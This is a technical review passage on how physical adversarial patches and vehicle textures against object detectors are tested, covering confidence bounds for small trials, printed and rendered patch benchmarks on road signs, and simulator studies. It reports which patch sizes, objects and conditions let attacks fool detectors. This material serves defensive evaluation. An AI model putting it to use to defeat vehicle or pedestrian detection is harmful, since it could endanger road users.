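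Covering part of an object can also help the model. On a box truck with a large, featureless body, a plain grey square on the roof improved one model's outline of the truck in 96% of images. An attack placed there has to cancel that improvement before it makes the outline worse than it is on the uncovered truck.

The measured effect of an adversarial design depends on the control it is compared with. In Zhu and colleagues' digital tests, Faster R-CNN had an mAP of 52.5% with a patch of random noise, 45.6% with a white patch and 29.3% with the adversarial patch. The adversarial design therefore lowered mAP by 23 points compared with noise, but only 16 compared with white. Testing several plain and random patterns and comparing the attack with the most damaging one gives a more cautious estimate.

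### What small samples allow

Printing and filming take time, so physical trials are often small, and some tests with real cars consist of only three runs. Suppose an attack succeeds with probability *p* in each trial and the trials are independent. The chance that it fails *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance is 5%:

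$$p_{upper} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If the attack fails in all *n* trials, the one-sided 95% upper bound on its success rate is 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>, or about 63% for *n* = 3. If it succeeds in all *n* trials, the lower bound is 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>, or about 37% for *n* = 3.

| Independent trials | Upper bound if none succeed | Lower bound if all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 37% |
| 10 | 26% | 74% |
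| 20 | 14% | 86% |
| 60 | 5% | 95% |
| 300 | 1% | 99% |

An attack that fails in all three of its trials could still work more than half the time. Yan and colleagues ran 20 trials at each combination of distance and angle, which could at best establish that the attack succeeds at least 86% of the time at that combination.

Shrestha and colleagues reported their failed trial well. None of their printed patches succeeded, and they gave an upper bound of 13.3% on the success rate instead of declaring the models safe. That is the bound for 21 independent trials with no successes. The patch had succeeded 12.1% of the time in simulation, which is below the bound, so printing may have removed its effect entirely or not weakened it at all.

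Recording a video does not solve the problem of small samples, because neighbouring frames show the same print on the same object in the same light, from almost the same angle. If the attack fails in one frame, it will probably fail in the next. Ten seconds of video at 30 frames per second contain 300 frames. If the attack fails in all of them, the formula for independent trials gives an upper bound of 1% on its success rate when each frame counts as a trial, but 95% when the whole video counts as one.

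The right answer usually lies somewhere in between. A standard formula from survey statistics estimates how many independent trials the frames are worth:

$$n_{eff} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here *n* is the total number of frames, *m* is the number from each video, and *ρ* is the correlation between the outcomes of two frames from the same video. With three videos of 100 frames each and a correlation of 0.5, the 300 frames are equivalent to about six independent trials. If the attack failed in every frame, the upper bound on its success rate would be 39%.

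Shrestha and colleagues had 2,534 simulated test images of only three vehicles. They calculated uncertainty by repeatedly drawing three vehicles at random, with replacement, instead of drawing images. One draw in nine contains the same vehicle three times, so a 95% interval can exclude zero only if the attack works on each of the three vehicles. The resulting intervals are wide, which is appropriate for a claim about vehicles in general. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability* uses a regression method that allows for correlation between the frames of one run.

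What counts as a new trial depends on the claim. To show that one particular shirt works, a tester has to try it on different days, in different places and on different wearers. To show that a method of designing shirts works, the tester also has to compute and print several patterns.

### APRICOT: patches in everyday places

APRICOT tested three detectors that are now several generations old, so its success rates are mainly of historical interest. When Braunegg and colleagues pasted the patches into digital images, Faster R-CNN reported the intended object for 50% of the patches designed against it. In the photos of printed patches, the rate fell to 17%. The corresponding rates fell from 23% to 6% for SSD and from 39% to 3% for RetinaNet.

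Patch size, as well as printing and real light, could explain these losses. The patches generally filled about 2% of the picture in the photos, compared with 5% to 25% in the digital test. Among patches that filled less than 10% of the picture, Faster R-CNN reported the intended object in 15% of photos but only 7% of digital images. In the 11 photos where the patch filled more of the picture, the attack succeeded every time. The difference in size can therefore account for the whole loss for this detector. The other two detectors resisted small printed patches slightly better than small digital ones.

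The detectors reported some object on the patch, right or wrong, in 17% to 38% of the photos, depending on the detector. This is weaker evidence of an attack because the detectors often labelled round patches as frisbees or doughnuts and square ones as books or televisions, and they might also label an ordinary printed disc as a frisbee. The dataset contains no plain or random prints for comparison.

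The photos have remained useful for testing defences. *Segment and Complete* (2021) added exact outlines of the patches, so researchers could measure how well a program finds and removes them.

### The desert test: patches seen from above

*Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested printed patches in the Californian desert. The researchers fixed patches 4 feet (1.2 m) across to the roof of a Jeep and laid others along its route. A drone followed the Jeep, mostly at 400 feet (about 120 m), and recorded 22 videos. Sun glare, dust and trees interfered with the view. The researchers ran four versions of Faster R-CNN on the footage, three of which had extra training on overhead images. They had expected the patches to fail beyond some height, but they found no frame in which a patch worked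 as intended.

They made several checks to find out why. The same patches did produce false detections in close-up phone photos, while a photo of a white wall produced none, so the prints themselves could work. A patch they pasted digitally into a desert image also worked. The patch's design clearly mattered in their digital tests. For the version of the detector with extra training on aerial photos of cars, mAP was 0.45 with no patch, 0.27 with a large random patch and 0.00 with an adversarial patch of the same size.

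Hartnett and colleagues suspected that the patches were the wrong size. In the satellite images used to compute some of them, each pixel covered 30 cm of ground, so a patch 160 pixels wide represented a square 48 m across. The printed version was about 40 times smaller. In one digital example, shrinking the patch to 89.5% of its size removed its effect.

This explanation also limits what we can conclude from the test. EOT is meant to prepare a pattern for such changes, but Hartnett and colleagues used it for only one patch and varied the size only from half to double, far less than a factor of 40. They inspected the footage by eye, used one attack method and tested one Jeep. Even if every video had contained a patch and counted as an independent trial, 22 failures would leave an upper bound of 13% on the attack's success rate. The researchers concluded that the threat to overhead detection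 was not immediate, but also said that other physical attacks might work. The test is good evidence that a patch can succeed on a screen and fail completely outdoors, but we can't infer much from it about a patch designed for the right height.

### The scale-model test: camouflage on a toy-sized car

In *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (May 2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues reported much higher success with a texture that covers most of a vehicle. They computed the texture on four detectors at once, using views rendered from many angles at distances of 5 to 40 m, then printed it on matte film and applied it to a 1:18 scale model car.

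A scale model works as a substitute because a photograph does not record absolute size. An object of length *L* at distance *d* is *fL/d* pixels long in the picture, where *f* is the camera's focal length in pixels. A 1:18 model at 1 m therefore looks as large as the full-sized car at 18 m. The tester can easily vary the angle and light, but a tabletop has no haze or road dust, and small film panels may lie flatter than a wrap on a real car.

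Liu and colleagues counted an attack as successful when the detector's confidence score for the car fell below 50%. The attack succeeded in 65.7% of cases against the four detectors used to optimise it, 72.8% against other convolutional networks and 70.6% against transformers, a newer type of network. The rate may be lower for the first four because they are harder to fool, so the result doesn't show that unfamiliar models are generally easier to attack.

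The three rates were 9 to 11 points higher in simulation. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to differences between the simulated and real scenes, so it does not measure how much printing weakens the texture. They report the physical rates without the number of photos or a rate for a random texture. The trial shows that a printed texture can often fool detectors that its designers did not use, but readers cannot check whether a figure such as 65.71% is precise to two decimal places.

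The two tests used different attacks, so they do not show that detectors became easier to fool between 2022 and 2026. The desert patches covered part of a roof and were made from images at the wrong scale, while the later texture covered most of the car and its designers had prepared it for a range of distances.

### Scores that include looks and cost

An ASR says nothing about whether anyone would notice the pattern or be able to make it. Wei and colleagues propose a broader score, the hexagonal indicator of physical adversarial attacks (hiPAA), which combines six ratings between 0 and 1:

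$$\text{hiPAA} = 0.3\,E + 0.2\,R + 0.2\,S + 0.1\,A + 0.1\,P + 0.1\,C$$

*E* is effectiveness, the proportional fall in the model's accuracy, so a fall from 80% to 20% gives an *E* of 0.75. *R* is robustness, *S* is stealthiness, *A* is how acceptable the pattern looks, *P* is how practical the attack is and *C* is how cheap it is. Thirty volunteers rated stealthiness, looks and practicality on five-point scales.

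The robustness score is a count of how many of six factors a paper considered: other models, lighting, background, distance, angle and rotation. A paper that tests an attack from many distances can earn the same credit whether the attack succeeds or fails.

Attacks with similar totals can differ greatly in effectiveness and stealthiness. An early patch that makes a classifier label a banana as a toaster scores 1.00 for effectiveness and 0.24 for stealthiness. AdvCam, which disguises its pattern as a natural style, scores 0.40 and 0.88. Their totals are 0.66 and 0.64. Someone choosing which attacks to guard against may care about both scores, but measuring whether a model fails requires only the effectiveness score.

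Wei and colleagues acknowledge that fixed weights do not suit every situation. They also took the accuracy figures from the original papers, which used different datasets and measures, so even the effectiveness ratings are only roughly comparable. The six separate ratings are more useful than the total because a tester can use them to see which attacks are cheap and inconspicuous enough for someone to try.

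## Tests that render patches onto real photographs

Trials with printed patches cover few scenes. Pasting a patch into image files can cover thousands, but a simple paste doesn't match the lighting or camera angle. Some researchers instead keep the real photograph and have a program render only the patch, tilted and lit roughly as a print in that spot would be.

The most detailed example is *REAP* (Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2023), short for Realistic Adversarial Patch. It covers 14,651 road signs in 8,433 street photographs from around the world, whereas APRICOT has about 1,000 photographs. A computer with one graphics card can run the whole test in about five hours, and another laboratory can repeat it exactly. The detectors and attacks date from 2023 or earlier, so the success rates apply to that period.

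### Fitting the patch to the sign

The photographs come from Mapillary Vistas, a public dataset that includes the outline of every sign but not its type. Hingun and colleagues trained a classifier to supply the type. For each sign, a program fits an ellipse or a polygon to the outline and checks that the shape matches the classifier's answer. A person looks at any sign where the two disagree, such as a triangular outline classified as an octagon. The researchers also checked all the results by eye.

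The program next picks four reference points, such as four corners of an octagon. These fix a perspective transform, which takes a point (*u*, *v*) on a flat drawing of the sign to a point (*x*, *y*) in the photo:

$$x = \frac{au+bv+c}{gu+hv+1}, \qquad y = \frac{du+ev+f}{gu+hv+1}$$

Each of the four points gives two equations, enough to solve for the eight unknowns, *a* to *h*. Dividing by *gu* + *hv* + 1 makes the far side of a tilted sign look smaller than the near side. A triangle's three corners are enough for only six unknowns, so on triangular signs *g* and *h* are set to zero and the far side does not shrink.

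To give the patch a size in inches, Hingun and colleagues assumed that each type of sign has one standard American size. A stop sign is 36 inches across, so a patch of 10 by 10 inches covers about 9% of it. The patch sizes are approximate, because stop signs also come in a 24-inch version, on which the same patch would cover 21%, and many of the photos are from other countries.

### Matching the light

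REAP changes the brightness and contrast of the patch with one line of arithmetic:

$$P_{relit} = \alpha P + \beta$$

*P* is a pixel value in the digital patch, from 0 for black to 1 for white. To estimate α and β from the sign in the photo, the program pools the red, green and blue values of all the sign's pixels. It sets β to the 20th percentile of these values and α to the 80th percentile minus the 20th.

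Suppose a stop sign in the shade has a 20th percentile of 0.15 and an 80th percentile of 0.55. Then β is 0.15 and α is 0.40. For a sign in the sun with percentiles of 0.30 and 0.90, β is 0.30 and α is 0.60.

| Digital patch | On the shaded sign | On the sunlit sign |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (black) | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 (grey) | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| 1 (white) | 0.55 | 0.90 |

The patch loses 60% of its contrast in the shade and 40% in the sun. Without this adjustment, it would keep its full range from black to white on both signs, giving the detector a stronger pattern than any print could produce there.

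The estimate can go wrong because it depends on the sign's colours. If a white sign has dark lettering on less than a fifth of its surface, both percentiles fall on white, so α is close to zero and the patch almost disappears. The formula also applies the same α and β to red, green and blue, so it can't imitate coloured light.

After relighting the patch, the program warps it with the perspective transform and blends it into the photo. Every step is differentiable, so a tester can optimise a patch through the whole rendering, as in EOT.

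### How close the rendering comes to a real print

To check the method, Hingun and colleagues photographed 11 real signs in four scenes, with and without a printed patch. They rendered the patch onto each of the 44 photos without a patch and compared the result with the photo of the printed one. The perspective transform placed the patch's corners with about a third less error than shifting and scaling alone. The relit colours had a typical error of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the shaded sign above, the patch's range is only 0.40, so an error of that size is more than a quarter of it.

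The check somewhat favored the benchmark. The researchers marked the reference points by hand, while the benchmark has to infer them from outlines. They also chose the 20th percentile because it gave the lowest error on these same 44 pairs. This choice affects the results, since the mAP of the detector YOLOF under attack was 41.7% with the 5th percentile, 47.4% with the 20th and 50.4% with the 30th. Most importantly, the check compared pixels rather than detections. *AdvScene* later compared attack outcomes and found that flat overlays badly overestimate how well some attacks work when seen close up from an oblique angle.

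An independent experiment suggests that these tests are weakest at reproducing light. Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024), in *Breaking the Illusion*, put a printed patch among household objects, changed the conditions one at a time and tried to reproduce each change digitally. The digital results matched the physical ones well for changes in geometry. Both the printed and the digital patch still worked when tilted by up to 40 degrees, and both failed when rotated by more than 20 degrees in the plane of the picture.

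The effects of lighting on digital patches did not match those on printed ones. When the room was bright enough to overexpose the picture, the printed patch stopped working, while the digital one worked at every brightness. Under a coloured lamp, the detector's mAP was 0.40 with the real patch and 0.14 with the closest digital imitation found. This was a single indoor scene, but in both cases the digital version made the attack look stronger than it was. If REAP's lighting errors have the same effect, its attack success rates are still too high.

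REAP also has no separate step for the printer. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) compared three digital patches with their printed versions and found that 99.34% of the pixels differed, but that figure doesn't measure how large the differences were. REAP's error of 0.11 is more informative, and it already includes any error from printing the 44 patches.

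Later papers handle light in both simpler and more elaborate ways. *Fool the Stoplight* (2025), which attacks traffic light detectors, multiplies the brightness of patches meant for real-world use by a random factor between 0.4 and 1.6. This helps make a patch robust, but it is a poor way to test one, because a dark photo can get a bright patch. *MotionPatch* (2026) calculates the light on a pedestrian's clothing pixel by pixel from the surface's shape and the approximate position of nearby lamps. This matters more for a jacket than for a road sign, because a flat sign faces the light at one angle.

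### Real photographs compared with a drawn sign

The main version of REAP has 100 classes of sign, and a second version, REAP-S, has 11 classes based only on shape and size, such as "octagon" and "small diamond". For each class, Hingun and colleagues computed one patch with full knowledge of the detector. Their attack success rate counts signs that the detector misses or puts in the wrong class.

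They also built a synthetic benchmark like those in earlier papers. For each class, a program slightly rotates one clean drawing of a sign and pastes it onto street scenes. They adjusted the detectors' confidence thresholds so that the detectors missed about as many unpatched signs on one benchmark as on the other. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, averaged over the 11 classes.

| Detector | Drawn signs, 10 × 10 in | Real photos, 10 × 10 in | Real photos, 10 × 20 in | Real photos, two of 10 × 20 in |
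|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 73.1 | 39.2 | 56.1 | 82.0 |
| YOLOF | 88.6 | 38.9 | 52.8 | 86.1 |
| DINO | 56.9 | 28.0 | 38.4 | 83.5 |
| Faster R-CNN, adversarially trained | 43.9 | 5.1 | 23.5 | 53.6 |
| YOLOF, adversarially trained | 73.4 | 12.7 | 34.7 | 64.3 |
| DINO, adversarially trained | 22.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 4.3 |

For every detector, the synthetic benchmark overstates how often the small-patch attack succeeds. It can also mislead someone choosing between detectors. On drawn signs, the attack succeeds 73% of the time against both the trained YOLOF and the ordinary Faster R-CNN, but on real photos it succeeds 13% of the time against the YOLOF and 39% against the Faster R-CNN.

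Hingun and colleagues conclude that results on drawn signs do not predict results on real photos. The success rates support this. In seven of the classes, the patch fooled YOLOF on every drawn sign, but its success on real photos ranged from 25% to 89%. The ranking of the classes, however, is more consistent than they suggest. For Faster R-CNN, the four classes that are easiest to attack (squares, small diamonds, small rectangles and triangles) are the same on both benchmarks, as are the two hardest (large diamonds and upside-down triangles). Drawn signs can therefore help a tester find the most vulnerable kinds of sign, but not estimate how often an attack will succeed on real photos.

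Lighting explains part of the gap. Without the relighting step, the mAP of Faster R-CNN under attack fell from 53.2% to 39.3%, and that of YOLOF from 47.4% to 30.6%. Replacing the perspective transform with shifting and scaling lowered mAP by only 3.3 and 1.4 points. Leaving out the relighting raised attack success by 14 points for Faster R-CNN and 23 for YOLOF. The full gaps between the two benchmarks are 34 and 50 points, so more than half of each must come from something else. One likely reason is that a patch for the synthetic benchmark only has to work on a single drawing, rather than on many different signs as in REAP.

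The 39% for Faster R-CNN is an average over classes with very different results. The patch succeeded on 89% of small diamonds and 6% of large ones. It covers about 18% of a small diamond and 8% of a large one, which must account for some of the difference. However, the two classes have the same shape, so a detector that labels a small diamond as a large one counts as fooled, although that mistake would hardly matter for driving. Circles make up more than half of all the signs, and the patch succeeded on 26% of them. Weighting each class by its number of signs lowers the average to about 32%.

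### Detectors trained on patches

To adversarially train the detectors in the last three rows of the table, Hingun and colleagues computed a new patch for each training photo and placed it at random. The small patch then succeeded on only 5.1% of signs for Faster R-CNN and 0.1% for DINO, a transformer-based detector. Two large patches still fooled the trained Faster R-CNN and YOLOF more than half the time. In their conclusion, Hingun and colleagues mention a drop of about 5 points of mAP on clean images, but their results for the 100-class version show no such drop. Faster R-CNN rose from 72.9% to 73.3%, and DINO from 68.2% to 74.2%.

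To check whether their attack was simply too weak, the researchers computed a separate small patch for each photo. This raised the success rate to 16.0% on the trained Faster R-CNN, 28.2% on YOLOF and 2.7% on DINO. They call these figures upper bounds because a real attacker wouldn't know in advance exactly how the sign will appear on camera. The true limits could be higher, though, because the researchers ran the program for 100 steps instead of the usual 1,000 to save computing time, so it may not have found the best possible patches.

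They also tried transfer attacks, and saw no sign that the training had merely scrambled the signal the attack relies on. But their results show two of the warning signs of this problem listed in a review, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019). One is a transfer attack that works better than the direct attack. Patches computed on the trained YOLOF fooled the trained Faster R-CNN on 7.0% of signs, while patches computed on Faster R-CNN itself fooled it on 5.1%. The difference is small, but it shows that the direct attack had not found the best patch.

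The other warning is an attack without limits that still succeeds less than 100% of the time. Hingun and colleagues tried a patch large enough to cover any sign completely. It succeeded more than 99% of the time against the other five detectors, but only 66% of the time against the trained DINO. They suggest that DINO was recognising signs by their outline, which is plausible because the 11 classes are defined by shape and size. With 100 classes, where shape helps less, the rate rose to 78%. They acknowledge that the attack may also have failed to find better patches.

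The trained DINO also did better with patches than without them. On the 100-class version, it missed 9.4% of ordinary signs but only 1.8% of those with a small patch, whereas the untrained DINO's miss rate rose from 14.1% to 32.0%. A patch hides part of the sign, so it should not make the sign easier to read.

The most likely explanation is that the detector had learned to treat a patch as evidence of a sign, because patches appeared on signs during training. Similarly, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) warn in *PBCAT* that a patch at a fixed place in each box can reveal where the box is. REAP's random positions reduce this risk, but a patch anywhere on a sign still reveals that a sign is there.

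Researchers had seen something similar in classifiers. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), a model trained on a one-step attack correctly classified 76.6% of clean images and 86% to 89% of attacked ones. This effect is called label leaking because the alteration reveals the correct label. Hingun and colleagues also suspect overfitting to the attack. Consistent with this, DINO's advantage on patched images disappeared when they computed a patch for each photo. On the 11-class version, its mAP was 65.7% without patches, 75.1% with one patch per class and 63.7% with one patch per photo.

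A tester could find out by rendering the same patches, and some random ones, onto walls and lamp posts. If the detector reports signs there, the training has replaced a weakness to hiding attacks with a weakness to appearing attacks.

### Whether patches are a smaller threat than people believed

Hingun and colleagues conclude that patch attacks may be a smaller threat than people had believed, and that adversarial training may be enough to stop them. But the attack looks stronger in their tables than in their summary. In the summary, they give a success rate of less than 28% against undefended detectors. That roughly fits the result for DINO in the 11-class test, but the rate was 39% for both Faster R-CNN and YOLOF. They also write that the small patch raised the share of missed signs in that test by 8 to 12 points, while their table shows a rise of 23 to 32 points.

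Patch size is the biggest problem for the conclusion. Two patches of 10 by 20 inches succeeded on 82% to 86% of signs, and Hingun and colleagues say this is close to the size used in earlier work, such as Eykholt and colleagues' stop sign. REAP therefore mostly confirms the earlier results at that size, and shows that much smaller patches work much less often. Hingun and colleagues argue correctly that people would notice the large patches, but people who notice a sticker on a sign may not remove it.

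Medium-sized patches can also cause errors when printed and placed on real signs. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) tested a real speed limit sign with two printed bars covering about 19% of it, the same share that one 10 by 20 inch patch covers on a 36-inch stop sign. Four ordinary classifiers, each tested at four distances, read the sign correctly in only 6 of 16 cases. This test of classifiers on one sign shows that such a patch can work, but it is too small to give a reliable success rate.

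The conclusion also depends on the attack algorithms. The researchers tried four combinations of attack and optimiser, but the main results come from one attack. Another combination reached 48.0% against YOLOF, compared with 38.9% in the main results, and 17.7% against the trained YOLOF, compared with 12.7%. All four optimised the pattern inside a given outline. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025) describes work in which attackers choose the position along with the pattern, because the two are closely linked. Attacks have also improved since 2023, and Zhu and colleagues' patches for unseen detectors are one example.

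The imagined attacker also had only 5 photos per class in the 100-class version and 50 in the other. Hingun and colleagues kept the number low to leave enough signs for testing, and they accept that more photos might help the attacker. They wanted one sticker that works on every sign of a type. An attacker targeting a single stop sign has an easier task and can photograph that sign many times.

Other evidence does support their scepticism. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines* (2024) found that three classifiers commonly used in this research are easier to attack than general-purpose ones, so papers that tested only those three probably overstated the danger. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) found that known attacks did much worse than expected against commercial systems overall, though they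 succeeded every time against certain functions.

REAP can't show whether a patch works on nearby signs or only on distant ones, because the photos don't record the distance to the sign and each shows the scene from a single position.

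## Tests in simulated and reconstructed scenes

A simulator, unlike a street photograph, lets the tester move the camera around an object, change the weather and time of day, and retake exactly the same pictures with another pattern on the object. It also outputs the true bounding box of each object, so nobody has to draw the boxes by hand. Many of these tests use CARLA, an Unreal Engine driving simulator in which a tester can replace the surface of any vehicle or pedestrian.

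Simulated tests can mislead in two ways. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) call it false confidence when the simulator does not expose a failure that happens in reality, and a false alarm when a failure in the simulator does not happen in reality. An adversarial pattern creates false confidence if it fails to fool the vision system in simulation but fools it on the road. They surveyed 235 studies of differences between simulation and reality in tests of driving systems, and 94% of the studies reported some kind of measurement or validation. Only 61, about a quarter, used more than one kind of measure, for example comparing both the camera images and the car's behaviour.

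### 48 detectors under the same conditions

In *PADetBench*, Lian, Pan and colleagues (2024) used CARLA to compare 23 published attacks and 48 detectors. For each pattern they rendered 7,200 pictures, covering every combination of three objects, ten kinds of weather, eight directions around the object, two camera elevations, five distances and three places. They also made smaller sets in which only one condition varied. In total they ran 8,256 evaluations, each testing one detector on one set of pictures.

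Their attack success rate is not a share of trials. It is the share of the detector's recall that the pattern removes, where recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds:

$$\text{ASR} = 1 - \frac{\text{recall with the pattern}}{\text{recall without the pattern}}$$

If recall falls from 90% to 60%, the attack success rate (ASR) is 33%. The rate is negative if the detector finds more objects when the pattern is present than when it is absent, which happened with some of the clothing patterns.

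Vehicle patterns lowered the detectors' average recall by up to 50%, and clothing patterns by less than 20%. ACTIVE, a texture that covers a whole vehicle, had a success rate above 70% on some detectors. EfficientNet, RTMDet, DDQ and the YOLO detectors were the most robust, but high accuracy on ordinary pictures did not guarantee robustness. This ranking is based almost entirely on transfer attacks, because the patterns were taken from earlier papers and had mostly been computed on older detectors. Patterns computed on the newer detectors could be much more effective.

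The benchmark also includes vehicles covered in random noise, and the noise caused much of the drop in mAP. The table gives mAP for vehicles in per cent.

| Detector | Ordinary paint | Random noise | ACTIVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8 | 92.9 | 79.1 | 76.1 |
| EfficientNet | 88.1 | 71.1 | 50.6 |
| ATSS | 83.0 | 47.7 | 23.1 |
| Faster R-CNN | 77.2 | 37.5 | 14.1 |
| DETR | 63.6 | 11.4 | 4.8 |

ACTIVE removed 59 points on DETR and 17 on YOLOv8, compared with 52 and 14 for noise. On YOLOv8, six of the eight vehicle patterns in the comparison removed fewer points than noise. This may be partly because some of those patterns had a different purpose, such as making a model misjudge distance.

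Lian and colleagues repeated some of the tests without rain, snow, fog, darkness or distant cameras. YOLOv7 then scored 85 with random noise and 41 with ACTIVE, close to the 86 and 42 in the paper that introduced ACTIVE. In the full benchmark, its mAP was 77% with noise and 76% with ACTIVE. The comparison is rough because Lian and colleagues do not name the measure behind the 85 and 41, but it suggests that ACTIVE's advantage over noise shrank from 44 points in easy conditions to about 1 point in the full benchmark.

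The clothing patterns did much worse than in their original tests. Lian and colleagues report median success rates of 0% to 7% across the 48 detectors for ten of the patterns. They suggest that vehicle patterns did better because they were optimised in 3D, while most clothing patterns were flat. That can't be the whole explanation, because AdvCaT, the camouflage clothing that Hu and colleagues optimised on a 3D body, had a median of 0%. In its original tests, the printed clothes had fooled Faster R-CNN in 86% of images. However, AdvCaT transferred poorly between some detectors even in those tests, and the simulator's pedestrians wear different clothes from the ones it was designed for.

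Patterns for traffic signs also had little effect. Eykholt and colleagues' stop sign pattern lowered YOLOv8's recall from 94% to 87%, and two other patterns did not lower it.

As evidence that the images are realistic, Lian and colleagues ask readers to pick out the simulated ones from a page of pictures, all of which come from Unreal. The pictures are convincing, but even if people cannot tell them from photographs, a detector might give different answers on the two.

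### Why a pattern pasted onto finished frames misleads

Lian and colleagues loaded each pattern into the simulator as part of the object's surface. *ALLUDE* (Phute, Greenhalgh and colleagues, 2026) describes a common shortcut. The simulator draws the object with a plain coloured area, like a green screen, and a second program finds the corners of that area in each finished frame and pastes the pattern there.

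If the program misplaces a corner of the pasted pattern by a couple of pixels, the pattern can look quite different from one frame to the next, although a printed pattern would stay the same. Phute and colleagues argue that this makes attacks look stronger than they are. The pasted pattern also does not respond to the light in the scene, so a pattern that works when pasted can fail when the simulator renders it with the scene's lighting.

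Unreal is not differentiable, so a tester can't optimise a texture directly through it. Phute and colleagues' system, ALLUDE, therefore alternates between Unreal and Mitsuba, a differentiable renderer. Unreal captures the scene, and Mitsuba draws the object with the current texture. ALLUDE runs the detector on Mitsuba's images and adjusts the texture to make the detector fail. Unreal then loads the new texture and renders the test frames.

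### 100 simulated attacks

ALLUDE offers 10 objects, 5 camera paths, 9 weather and lighting conditions, 4 optimisers and 3 detectors, which makes 5,400 combinations. Phute and colleagues sampled 100 of them so that each option came up about equally often. In 14, the detector could not find the object even without an attack, so these were no test of the attack. Of the other 86 attacks, 40 succeeded, meaning they lowered the detector's mAP for the object to below 0.5.

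The type of object affected attack success most (p = 0.002). Attacks succeeded in 8 of 8 attempts on the traffic light, 8 of 10 on the bus, 3 of 10 on the stop sign, 1 of 10 on the pedestrian and 0 of 10 on the fire hydrant. Phute and colleagues suggest that detectors recognise pedestrians and hydrants mainly by their outlines, which a surface pattern can't change.

There are other possible reasons. Each object stood in only one place, so the test can't separate the effect of the object from that of its surroundings. The attack could change the whole surface of most objects, but only the pedestrian's clothes and the stop sign's face. Phute and colleagues acknowledge that Unreal applies textures differently to different objects, so the same limit on the pattern allows a bigger visible change on some objects than on others.

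The camera path was the only other significant factor (p = 0.020). Attacks succeeded 78% of the time with a fixed, raised camera, 65% with a close orbit, 45% with a wide orbit, 41% with a fixed camera in front of the object and 20% with a flyover. Phute and colleagues conclude that more complex paths are harder for the attacker. The flyover result supports this, but attacks succeeded more often with the close orbit than with the fixed camera in front.

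Success rates did not differ significantly between detectors, optimisers or weather conditions, but with so few attacks, that is weak evidence that these factors don't matter. The rates ranged from 38% against YOLOv11 to 56% against Faster R-CNN, a gap that would be important if it were real, but each detector faced only about 30 attacks. Phute and colleagues optimised and scored each pattern in the same weather, so the weather result suggests that an attacker can find a pattern for any weather, not that one pattern works in all of them.

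### A random texture that hides a car at night

To test fixed patterns, Phute and colleagues put six textures on a simulated Audi and ran DETR on the pictures. One texture was the ordinary paint and another was random noise. Three more, CAMOU, FCA and RAUCA, came from earlier papers that used other detectors. Phute and colleagues computed the sixth on DETR itself, in a simulated scene at noon in clear weather with the raised camera, so it had an advantage over the others.

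The table gives mAP for the car in some of the conditions, and a lower value means a more effective attack. The first six columns use the raised fixed camera, and the last two use a moving camera at noon in clear weather.

| Texture | Clear noon | Medium fog | Light rain | Night | Heavy rain | Heavy fog | Close orbit | Flyover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paint | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
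| Random noise | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| CAMOU | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| FCA | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| RAUCA | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Computed on DETR | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.76 | 0.78 |

RAUCA and the texture computed on DETR scored 0.00 in all nine weather and lighting conditions, which Phute and colleagues describe as suppression that does not depend on the weather. But random noise also scored 0.10 or less in five of those conditions (dusk, night, medium rain, heavy rain and heavy fog), so the design of a texture could lower the score there by at most another 0.10. The evidence that the design matters comes mainly from clear noon, light fog and medium fog, where noise had no effect.

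The choice of control makes the biggest difference for CAMOU. At night, its attack gain was 100 points when measured against ordinary paint and zero against random noise. Over all nine conditions, its average mAP was 0.49, compared with 0.42 for noise, so CAMOU was the weaker attack. In heavy fog, the detector found the car with CAMOU every time but never found the car with noise.

These results come from one car, one noise texture and one detector, DETR, which seems unusually sensitive to noise. In Lian and colleagues' table above, noise cut DETR's mAP from 64% to 11%, but YOLOv8's only from 93% to 79%. A tester therefore needs the random control for every detector and condition. If a detector also misses cars with busy but harmless paint at night, the problem isn't limited to attacks, and the developer should probably start by adding such cars to the training data.

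The two textures that had worked at noon with the raised camera were clearly much weaker when the camera moved. RAUCA went from 0.00 to between 0.49 and 0.59 on the three moving paths, and the texture computed on DETR went from 0.00 to between 0.76 and 0.95. Phute and colleagues report that every texture weakened substantially, but CAMOU, FCA and random noise had no effect at noon with the raised camera and did slightly more damage when the camera moved. On the close orbit and the flyover, only RAUCA beat random noise.

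### Rebuilding a real scene from photographs

A street in a simulator may look nothing like the place where a camera will be used. *AdvScene* describes a way to test a patch in a digital copy of a real place. The copy consists of 3D Gaussians, which are soft, coloured blobs. Each has a position, a size, a direction in which it is stretched, a colour and an opacity. A large number of them together look like the scene, and a program can draw them from positions where nobody took a photograph. The test has four steps:

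1. Photograph the scene without the patch from many positions. A program works out where the camera was each time and fits the Gaussians to the photographs.
2. Choose one view, called the anchor view, and compute a patch for the target object in it with an ordinary attack. The patch does not change after this.
3. Embed the patch in the digital scene.
4. Draw the scene from new positions, with and without the patch, and run the model on the pictures.

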